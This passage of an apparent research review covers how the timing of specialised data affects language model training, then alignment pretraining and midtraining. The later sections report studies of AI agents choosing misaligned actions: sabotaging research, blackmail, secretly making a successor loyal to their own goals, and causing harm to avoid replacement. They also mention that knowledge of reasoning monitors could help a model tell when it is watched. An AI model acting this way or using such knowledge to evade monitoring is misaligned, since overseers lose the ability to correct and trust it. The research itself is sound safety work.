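The sum of squared gradients can't grow without limit. If the learning rate is small enough, every step lowers the new loss by at least half of *η* times the squared gradient. The whole of fine-tuning cannot lower the new loss by more than the distance from its starting value to its best possible value, *L*\*<sub>new</sub>. The squared gradients therefore add up to at most 2/*η* times that distance, and substituting this gives

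$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_K)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\le-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+M\eta\left[L_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)-L^{*}_{\text{new}}\right]$$

The left side is the amount of forgetting. On the right, the sum measures how much the old and new gradients conflict during fine-tuning, and the bracket measures how much the model still has to learn when fine-tuning begins. A model already trained on some code has less to learn about Python, which lowers the upper limit on forgetting.

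This upper bound makes precise the claim that starting from a high loss leads to more forgetting, but lowering the bound need not lower the forgetting itself. The bracketed term also depends only on how good the model is at the new task when fine-tuning starts, so a late stage of CPT that brought the model to the same loss on code would shrink the term as much as early exposure. To account for timing, Liu and colleagues multiply each midtraining step by a factor that never increases as pretraining goes on. They assume this decline in plasticity and do not measure it.

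### The learning rate as an alternative explanation

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the learning rate follows a cosine schedule from 0.0003 down to 0.000001. By 105 billion tokens it has fallen to about a tenth of its peak, so data introduced that late can hardly change the model. The results would therefore look much the same whether the cause was a plasticity window or the low learning rate.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that the best time to add specialised data depended on the learning rate schedule. The researchers pretrained a model of 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. Some runs put the mathematics at the very end, with no web text mixed in, while others introduced it earlier, mixed with web text. Earlier mixing gave the lower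 final loss on mathematics when the learning rate declined throughout these 21 billion tokens, but unmixed mathematics at the end was best when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal occurred in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model of training. If *γ*(*t*) is the share of specialised data at time *t*, the effect of that data depends on

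$$R=\int \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

which counts each specialised token in proportion to the learning rate at which the model sees it. With a constant rate, *R* is the same for every schedule that uses the same number of specialised tokens. Saving them for the end then helps because they remove the random error that earlier steps left behind. With a falling rate, earlier data has a larger *R*, which can outweigh that benefit.

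The same sum can be worked out for Liu and colleagues' runs from their published schedule, assuming that the pure-code run kept to it. Dividing by the peak rate turns it into an equivalent number of code tokens seen at the peak:

| Code in the mixture | Code tokens | Equivalent tokens at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% from 12.6 billion | 23 billion | 11.6 billion |
| 100% from 83 billion | 45 billion | 5.4 billion |
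| 10% from 42 billion | 8.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 20% from 63 billion | 13.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 30% from 84 billion | 13.2 billion | 1.5 billion |

By this measure, the pure-code run had less than half as much effective training on code as the 20% mixture. Raising the share from 10% to 30% while delaying the start halved the effective amount. Both results can be explained without a plasticity window.

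The calculation does not explain why 80% code was worse than 10% when both started at 105 billion tokens. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the share of curated data was raised over the last tenth of pretraining. This produced the developers' best score under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but under a cosine schedule it scored slightly below leaving the data unchanged. The developers suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a change of data and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so. A sudden switch to 80% code could do harm for the same reason.

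A team that starts a separate CPT run can raise the learning rate again, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Their results are therefore evidence against adding specialised data at the end of a cosine schedule, but little evidence about a later run with its own schedule. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* found the lowest loss in all 19 of its sweeps when the learning rate was still high as the mathematics or code was added and fell only towards the end. This supports Kotha and Liang's request for checkpoints from before the decay. However, the paper measures success only by loss, and its "earlier" data still arrives after 200 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

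Specialised data may work best somewhere between the beginning and the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) runs a finished model over its training data in the original order and plots the loss. A low point on this curve marks data that the model has retained well. If the learning rate falls in abrupt steps, the lowest point can come well before the end. The researchers retrained models with the same high-quality data in different tenths of the run, and validation loss was lowest when the data was placed at the curve's low point. The shape of the curve depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, so a developer can predict it before training. The researchers used the method to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

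The best timing may also depend on the kind of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much each text moved a model towards its final parameters. Literature was prominent among the most influential texts early in pretraining, while science and mathematics became more prominent later. This is a reason to doubt that technical data should always come as early as possible, although a text that influences the parameters more does not necessarily improve the model's abilities more.

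### Whether long pretraining makes a model harder to change

Plasticity loss does occur in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They restarted the optimizer for each language and returned the learning rate to the same peak, so a decayed learning rate can't explain the results.

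More pretraining at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, presumably because they carried over something from the other languages. It later made all the models slower to learn. This decline began later in larger models, though the delay grew more slowly than model size. It began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, in the model with 83 million parameters. The decline also occurred when the researchers mixed the languages instead of training on them in turn.

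Without its embeddings, Liu and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model is almost the same size as this 83-million-parameter one. Liu and colleagues' entire pretraining run used less than half of 280 billion tokens. The data and schedules differed, but this kind of plasticity loss probably had not begun by the time they added code late in training.

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier Ai2 model, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a science test. Springer and colleagues also added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller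 models. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more this noise raised its loss on general text.

This supports the claim that late changes cause more forgetting, which is a separate problem from a lost ability to learn. A lower learning rate limits the damage but also limits what the model learns. The effect had not appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model after 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B had roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, and Olmo 3 had about 850.

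### Repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining

A company with a small private collection of documents usually fine-tunes an existing model on them. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Datology AI argues that this often costs more in the long run, and that such data should be added as early in pretraining as possible. Datology AI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers to prepare data for pretraining.

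Its researchers took three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering music in text notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with one collection making up 0.1% to 5% of the mixture. If *T* is the length of pretraining, *δ* the share of specialised data and *D* the size of the collection, the model goes through the collection

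$$E=\frac{T\,\delta}{D}$$

times, or about 33 times at a share of 5%. They then fine-tuned these models and an ordinary one on the same collection, stopping when the loss on unseen text stopped improving.

| Collection | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
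| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The models with early exposure also forgot less of the general text during fine-tuning. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than an ordinary model three times its size, which is why the figure is above 100%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test rose by up to 6 percentage points.

Unlike Liu and colleagues' results, these do not depend on a decayed learning rate. The researchers used a schedule meant for 2 trillion tokens and stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still close to its peak. They argue that early exposure helps because it prevents overfitting. A model fine-tuned only on the specialised collection begins to overfit after about five passes. In pretraining, the general text in every batch keeps the model from memorising the collection, even after many more passes.

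The comparison with the larger model is less useful to someone choosing what to buy or train, because the 3-billion-parameter model had also trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas current open models have trained on trillions. Datology AI estimates that the smaller model's lower running costs would cover its pretraining cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. That estimate, too, assumes that the customer would otherwise fine-tune the lightly trained larger model.

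Early exposure to specialised data helps most when the general corpus contains little of the relevant material. The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models to translate from English to Japanese, varying the amount of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining and adding translated sentence pairs either early or only in fine-tuning. When Japanese made up 10% of the pretraining text, adding the pairs early reduced the final loss by about 2%. At 0.1%, the reduction was about 5%, and lowering the share further made little difference.

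### Dilution and timing

The researchers used music data to test whether replay during fine-tuning could prevent overfitting in the same way. They made 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning mixture general text. Using 10% helped the ordinary model, but it still did worse than a model that had seen the music early and was fine-tuned without replay.

They conclude that replay cannot replace early exposure. But general text made up at least 95% of the early mixtures and at most 20% of the fine-tuning mixtures. The specialised data was therefore much more diluted in the early mixtures, and this comparison can't separate the effect of dilution from the effect of timing. A late stage with 95% general text and a high learning rate would be a fairer test of timing.

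One of their own experiments comes close to this, and it favours late data. Using a collection of only 30 million tokens of music, they pretrained a model on 180 billion tokens of general text and then on 20 billion tokens with 1% music. This worked better than including the music from the start at any share they tried. Datology AI attributes the poor results of early exposure here to excessive repetition, which is plausible for the higher shares. But 0.1% of the full 200 billion tokens is 200 million tokens of music, the same amount as 1% of the last 20 billion, so both repeat the collection about seven times. At the lower share, each pass is spread over 30 billion tokens of training, so the model may have forgotten much of the music between passes.

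With 3 million tokens of music, the late mixture overfitted too, after about 67 passes. The company's advice to add specialised data "as early in training as possible" therefore applies better to its collections of 300 million tokens than to small ones, and a private collection may well be small.

### Predicting when repetition becomes harmful

The best share of specialised data falls as pretraining gets longer. With 300 million tokens of music, 10% was best for runs below about 30 billion tokens, while 2% to 5% was better at 200 billion. An ordinary power law can't describe this, because it only falls, whereas the loss of an overfitting model eventually rises. Datology AI's researchers therefore add two power laws, one for the loss on the training text and one for the gap between training text and unseen text:

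$$L_{\text{unseen}}(T,\delta)=A\,T^{\,b(\delta)}+C(\delta)+G(\delta)\,T^{\,g(\delta)}$$

The exponent *b* is negative, so the training loss falls as the run gets longer. The exponent *g* is positive, so the gap grows. *C* is the level that the training loss approaches, and *A* and *G* set the size of the two effects. Each exponent is a weighted average of a value for general text and a value for specialised text:

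$$b(\delta)=\delta\,b_{\text{special}}+(1-\delta)\,b_{\text{general}}$$

and likewise for *g*. A higher share of specialised data makes the training loss fall faster but also makes the gap grow faster. Early in a run the falling term dominates, and later the growing one does.

When fitted to shares of up to 5%, the law predicted that a 10% mixture would begin to overfit at about 70 billion tokens, or about 23 passes through the music, which was roughly correct. Another power law describes how much fine-tuning lowers the loss after a given amount of pretraining. Together, the two laws correctly predicted that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens. A developer could choose a share by fitting such curves to a few short runs. However, the published tests cover only a few collections, and the models were much smaller than most companies would deploy.

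### What a later round of fine-tuning reveals

Including specialised data early may have an advantage that is not yet visible when specialised training ends. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that a model keeps an ability better through later training if relevant data makes up a few per cent of its pretraining mixture. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments in detail.

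In one experiment, models with 135 million parameters were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens of C4, trained on music or instructions, and finally fine-tuned on a different subject. In some runs, part or all of the music data also appeared once in pretraining. After the music stage, models with and without this early exposure had almost the same loss on music. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music. Early exposure also gave a better compromise between old and new abilities in three other sequences of music, chemistry and instructions, and in models with 1 billion parameters.

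The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed amount. Each model saw the music data exactly once, divided between pretraining and the later music stage. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss on music right after the music stage, but lowered it after the later training on chemistry. It is therefore better to save the data for the later stage if the model will be used as it is, but a developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model would do better to put some in pretraining.

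Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. This network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and patterns that are too weak remain at zero. If the data includes a small amount of music from the start, the network can develop features used only for music. Without early exposure, it has to adapt features that it also uses for other subjects, and training on chemistry then overwrites them. The theory explains how early exposure could help, but it assumes that a feature at zero when the music stage begins stays at zero, so late training can't create music features. In a real language model, parameters are rarely exactly zero, and long CPT on music might well develop such features.

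Other methods can provide some of this resistance to forgetting late in training. In the smaller models, replaying 1% general text during the music or instruction stage further reduced later forgetting, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both methods added to the benefit of early exposure rather than replacing it. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replay did less to protect the specialised ability but still helped preserve general performance. All these results are measured as loss, and none of the experiments used preference training or reinforcement learning.

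### Reasoning data in a larger model

Most of these models have 1 billion parameters or fewer. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of early data, training four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, including mathematics and code. For the other three, worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science made up 20% of the mixture, or about 200 billion tokens. These solutions came from a large, varied collection, a small collection of higher quality, or both.

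They then fine-tuned all four on the high-quality collection. These are the average scores on tests of mathematics, science, code and instruction following after SFT, with the average for the base models on a different set of tests:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality collection | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
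| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the high-quality collection to the varied one did not raise the base model's average score, but it raised the score after SFT by about 4 points. As with Feng and colleagues' music data, a benefit of early data appeared only after more training. Repetition may partly explain why the high-quality collection did worse on its own. It has only 1.2 million examples, so training must have repeated them many times to fill 200 billion tokens.

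The researchers then doubled the SFT for the model without early reasoning data. Its average rose to 34.0, still below the other three models. They also applied reinforcement learning to the version of this model with the ordinary amount of SFT and to the model trained on both collections. The first averaged 37.9 and the second 56.7. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, they scored 12.3 and 45.2 respectively.

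These large differences in real abilities are good evidence that SFT of this size cannot replace 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Akter and colleagues also conclude that reasoning data must come early. But their SFT used 4.8 million examples, which is probably far less text than 200 billion tokens, and doubling the examples did not make the amounts equal. The SFT learning rate was also one sixtieth of the peak in pretraining.

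The experiment lacks a model that receives the same 200 billion tokens of reasoning data after ordinary pretraining, mixed with general text and at a learning rate high enough for the model to learn from them. Parmar and colleagues' continued pretraining run gives some reason to think such a model would do well. Their model had already been through a long pretraining, yet it gained more from training on a mixture with question-and-answer data only late in the continued run than from training on that mixture throughout.

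## Shaping conduct with documents about how AI systems behave

Developers can also influence a model's conduct by adding text to the data mixture that describes AI systems and the choices they make. They hope the trained model will make similar choices. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026, and very little of it compares adding the text early in training with adding it late.

### Where a model's picture of AI comes from

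Given a prompt containing the sentence "You are an AI assistant" followed by a dilemma, a base model predicts what an AI assistant would do next. This prediction, which is the starting point for post-training, depends on how the model's training text portrays AI systems. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers.

When a prompt gives a base model a role, the model draws from a distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours, which *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the alignment prior. An action is misaligned if it goes against what the developers intend, as when a model secretly resists being shut down. If a corpus mostly depicts AI as misaligned, a model trained on it may behave that way too, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Alignment pretraining tries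 to shift the prior by changing the corpus.

Anthropic has some evidence that a finished assistant can fall back on this prior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI agent could sabotage someone else's research. It sabotaged the research much less often when the agent was called Claude than when it had another name. The model's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had hardly covered agents that use software tools. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The effect of the name fits this explanation, but it shows only that some of the safety training was tied to the name. The remaining behaviour need not come from stories about AI.

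### Pretraining on good and bad examples

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed only in its text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the test's format.

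The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing the model that will replace it. It can give its successor the goals the developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the current AI's goals while appearing to follow the specification. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as keeping the AI running or gaining it resources. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

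Other language models then wrote news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction about AI systems in similar situations. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blogs and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. They wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions. The documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining.

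A further model trained on a corpus from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI. The filter rejected any document with a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating some of the rest. These are the percentages of misaligned choices by the base models:

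| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and this effect extended to questions that had no matching documents. Misaligned examples had little effect, and no measurable effect on the textbook questions.

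The result for ordinary web text is weaker evidence that the internet makes models misaligned than it may seem. With two options, a model that guessed or always picked the first one would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary text chose it slightly less than half the time, and it favoured one position more than the other models did. Filtering may therefore have helped partly by making the model less likely to pick by position, though a fall to 9% is too large to explain this way.

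### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final CPT run. The CPT run had a billion tokens, half of them documents about AI and half replayed midtraining data. It was about 0.2% as long as the training before it. Every model then went through the same post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of SFT followed by preference training. These are the percentages of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents:

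| Documents added | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned, final CPT run | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 |
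| Misaligned, final CPT run | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 |

The final CPT run used a tenth of the documents and finished within two points of the run that included documents throughout training. On the textbook questions, the gap was three points (12.6% misaligned choices compared with 9.6%). This is the most direct evidence that a late change in conduct can match an early one, at least on this kind of test.

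The late model lost more of its advantage during post-training, when its rate of misaligned choices rose by 14 points, compared with 4 for the model with documents throughout. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with music data. A model learned the data better in a late stage but retained it better if pretraining had included some of it. However, the final difference between the two models is too small to rely on. When the researchers repeated the comparison on the filtered corpus, the order reversed, with 11.9% for the CPT run and 15.6% for documents throughout. The difference also vanished when they added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the question, asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

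The reason midtraining alone did worse than the later CPT run is less clear. Both runs used 500 million tokens of documents and lowered the learning rate from the same peak to zero, so a decayed learning rate can't be the cause. The difference could come from the documents' share of the mixture, which was 1% in midtraining and 50% in CPT, or from CPT being closer to post-training. The result at least suggests that spreading a fixed set of documents thinly over midtraining is the worst of these three plans.

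Post-training made all the aligned models somewhat worse on this test. Tice and colleagues attribute this to its safety data, which mostly concerned toxic language and requests for dangerous help rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. A developer could presumably choose more relevant data, which might preserve more of the late model's advantage or make the documents less necessary. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, the same rate as the late model. It had far more pretraining and a fuller post-training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can get such a score without the documents.

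### Why bad examples sometimes helped

After post-training, the model that received misaligned examples throughout made misaligned choices 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the baseline. The models that received the same kind of document late stayed well above the baseline. Developers would not have predicted this from the base models, and Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation.

They suggest that a model may need to represent bad behaviour clearly before post-training can suppress it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this idea with experiments on toxic language. Adding toxic text to pretraining made the model more toxic before steering, but once the researchers steered its output, a model with 10% toxic data was less toxic than one with clean data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related result for a much larger model,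 trained on some of Tice and colleagues' documents before its reasoning training. On most tests of conduct in conversation, aligned and misaligned examples led to similar scores, and both were at least as good as no examples. OpenAI's researchers suspect that either kind of document makes questions of alignment more prominent to the model.

This explanation is incomplete, because if clear representations were enough, misaligned documents should also have helped when they came in the final CPT run. Perhaps post-training had too little time to undo such a recent and concentrated change. It is also unclear why the model with misaligned examples throughout became more aligned at the start of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same.

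### What the scores leave out

A model can do well on this test without behaving well over a long task. Each question is a single choice between two written options, and the right answer is usually obvious. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to act like a misaligned AI. A model trained on thousands of documents about AI systems that report their own mistakes may only have learned which answer fits those documents. The textbook questions are only a partial check on this, since the same model wrote them in the same style about many of the same risks.

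Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their error bars show variation between prompt formats, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The models are also too small for tasks in which an AI agent plans and uses tools.

Aligned documents hardly changed the base models' scores on the five main personality traits, such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on traits such as manipulativeness. The documents also didn't protect against the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning on insecure code. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. In contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice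 questions barely changed the rates of misaligned choices.

The effect on general ability is also less clear than the paper suggests. The researchers describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but their table shows 0.53 for the baseline and 0.47 for both versions given aligned documents late in training. The version given them throughout scored 0.51 on MMLU, but its accuracy on an easy science test was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the baseline. Averaged over seven tests, the late versions lost 2 points and the version given documents throughout lost 4.

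The documents may not have caused the drop in MMLU. Late versions with misaligned documents scored 0.53 and 0.52, and late aligned documents on top of the filtered corpus gave 0.52. But two separate runs ended at 0.47, so chance is not a very satisfying explanation either. A team using the method would need to check general knowledge before and after, and might want more than 50% replay.

### Which documents to write

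The researchers also tried fiction. One collection consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other followed a virtuous character through stories set in many places and periods. Both did much worse than documents about the situations in the test. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the text in a novel describes scenery and plot. A small model may also be unable to apply an AI character's behavior in a story to a decision about its own shutdown.

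Fiction worked much better at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories did not involve blackmail or sabotage, yet the model took harmful actions significantly less often in scenarios that gave it an incentive to take them. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

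The two teams used different models and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Anthropic's models are much more capable than the other team's. Its stories also narrated the character's reasons for acting well, which a list of good deeds would leave out. The researchers are unsure whether including these reasons matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

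Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with SFT on the same information, turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that SFT is a poor way to teach new facts, since a constitution is partly a set of new facts about the assistant. On open-ended questions about values, which depend more on conduct than on recall, the models trained on documents did only slightly better.

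Documents can also influence what a model learns from SFT. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this SFT, one copy had trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After SFT, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

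The researchers then applied this to scenarios in which an agent can avoid being replaced by doing harm. They trained the model on documents explaining why it should not cling to its own survival, then used SFT on simple conversations. The rate of harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5%. Neither the documents nor the SFT alone came close to this, and SFT without the documents only reduced the rate to 48% even when the examples included written-out reasoning. The rate for Qwen3-32B fell from 54% to 7%, but that model did about as well without the documents when it had enough SFT examples that included reasoning.

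These models had already finished pretraining, so at least some changes in conduct do not require access to the original corpus. The documents for the Qwen models came to about 41 million tokens, which almost any team could afford. But the experiments did not test adding the same documents during pretraining, so they can't show whether that would have worked better. The conversations also agreed with the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is much less reliable when later data conflicts with the documents.

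### Filtering compared with adding text

In Tice and colleagues' base models, adding aligned documents to the corpus lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while filtering out bad examples lowered it by 14. Doing both brought the rate down to 4.2%, compared with 9.2% from adding documents alone. After post-training, filtering no longer added a consistent benefit.

A team doing late training starts from a finished model, so it cannot filter text the model has already seen. This matters less if most of the benefit comes from the text developers add. Filtering also removes useful text. For example, the keyword filter rejected a report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mentioned conflict between intelligent species.

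With harmful content in general, filtering can backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, gave web documents a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They also used the harmful documents to make three kinds of new text:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful documents to keep the facts and explain the context. A web page showing a historical postcard of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened.
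- The worst documents became dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful and the other speaker refuses and gives a reason.
- These dialogues in turn became articles about the ethical questions involved, which the researchers call moral education.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. From the third row on, each model also includes everything in the row above.

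| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material cannot recognise a harmful request. This is plausible, but a five-point difference between single training runs is weak evidence. The gains from the added text are larger and all in the same direction.

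Right after instruction tuning, which included refusals, all the models complied with hardly any harmful requests. During later training on arithmetic, the model with ordinary pretraining lost much of its tendency to refuse such requests, while the model with safety data in pretraining lost little.

The two studies disagree about filtering partly because they removed different things. A model trained without text about malicious AI can still learn from history and crime novels that deception is bad, but removing all harmful content removes those examples too. Filtering may still be the better choice for specific information that a model should not have. Tice and colleagues cite detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help the model tell when it is being monitored.

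### When to start adding safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same safety data to study timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on text rated safe, and a fourth model trained only on such text throughout.

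The best time to start adding safety data during pretraining depended on how the model generated its answers. Under ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data started after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, a start at 20% was best. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, as in the earlier study.

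The other method, Maini and colleagues' safe beam search, relies on a special marker that they scattered through harmful text during pretraining, at about 5% of positions. A model trained this way learns to predict the marker where text is becoming harmful. As the model writes, the search develops several possible answers in parallel and, at each step, computes the probability that the marker would come next in each. It discards the half where the marker is most probable and continues with the most likely of the remaining answers. With this method, Sam and colleagues generally got the safest answers when the marked text was present from the beginning of pretraining.

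The researchers suggest that longer exposure helps safe beam search because it gives the model more chances to learn an accurate link between the marker and harmful content, which the method needs. Linear probes support this, since they separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly in the model that had the markers from the start. For ordinary sampling, the researchers speculate that a model has to learn language and general concepts first, and that safety data that comes too soon might teach it only shallow cues. They did not test this explanation. In an exception to the overall pattern, safe beam search held up better with a start at 20% or 60% than with a start at the beginning when an attacker added a string of characters optimised to make the model comply.

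Adding safety data early did not reduce general ability. The average score over seven tests was 37.2% with safety data from the beginning of training, 36.7% when it started 20% of the way through, 35.6% when it started 60% of the way through, and 36.1% with safe text only. The difference was clearest on trivia, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%, in the same order. The rewritten documents keep facts that a filter would discard, which may be why using more of them helped.

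Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not always make a model safer. That is a fair point about ordinary sampling, but not about safe beam search, where the model trained on the most marked text usually did best and the amount of that text could fully explain the result.

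All of these starting points are early for someone deciding whether to change a finished model. Even the 60% start leaves 240 billion tokens of training on the new mixture, compared with a billion in Tice and colleagues' CPT run. Maini and colleagues also tested a late version, in which the markers appeared only in instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model with markers in pretraining. But the early model had apparently also trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education, while the late one had ordinary pretraining. The comparison lacks a finished model that receives all of this text in a CPT run before instruction tuning.

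## Whether behaviour instilled late survives further training

Alignment midtraining means training a model on documents about good conduct, usually before it becomes an assistant. The model still has to go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the effects of midtraining last only if they survive those stages, even when the stages reward something slightly different. Baines and colleagues designed experiments to test this, with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of documents.

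### A task with two possible motives

In the main experiment, an AI dispatcher in an invented world assigns trading voyages to crews. Its motive can be either profit, which means choosing the crew with the lowest total price, or obedience to a charter whose rules never mention money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has made fewer than three trips that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest trips that year, and three more rules break ties.

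The training had three stages:

1. In alignment midtraining, Baines and colleagues trained all the parameters of a base model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, or about dispatchers who maximise profit. The documents imitate ordinary paperwork, such as memos and incident reports. An equal amount of general text served as replay, and control models received only general text.
2. In instruction tuning, the models trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant conversations.
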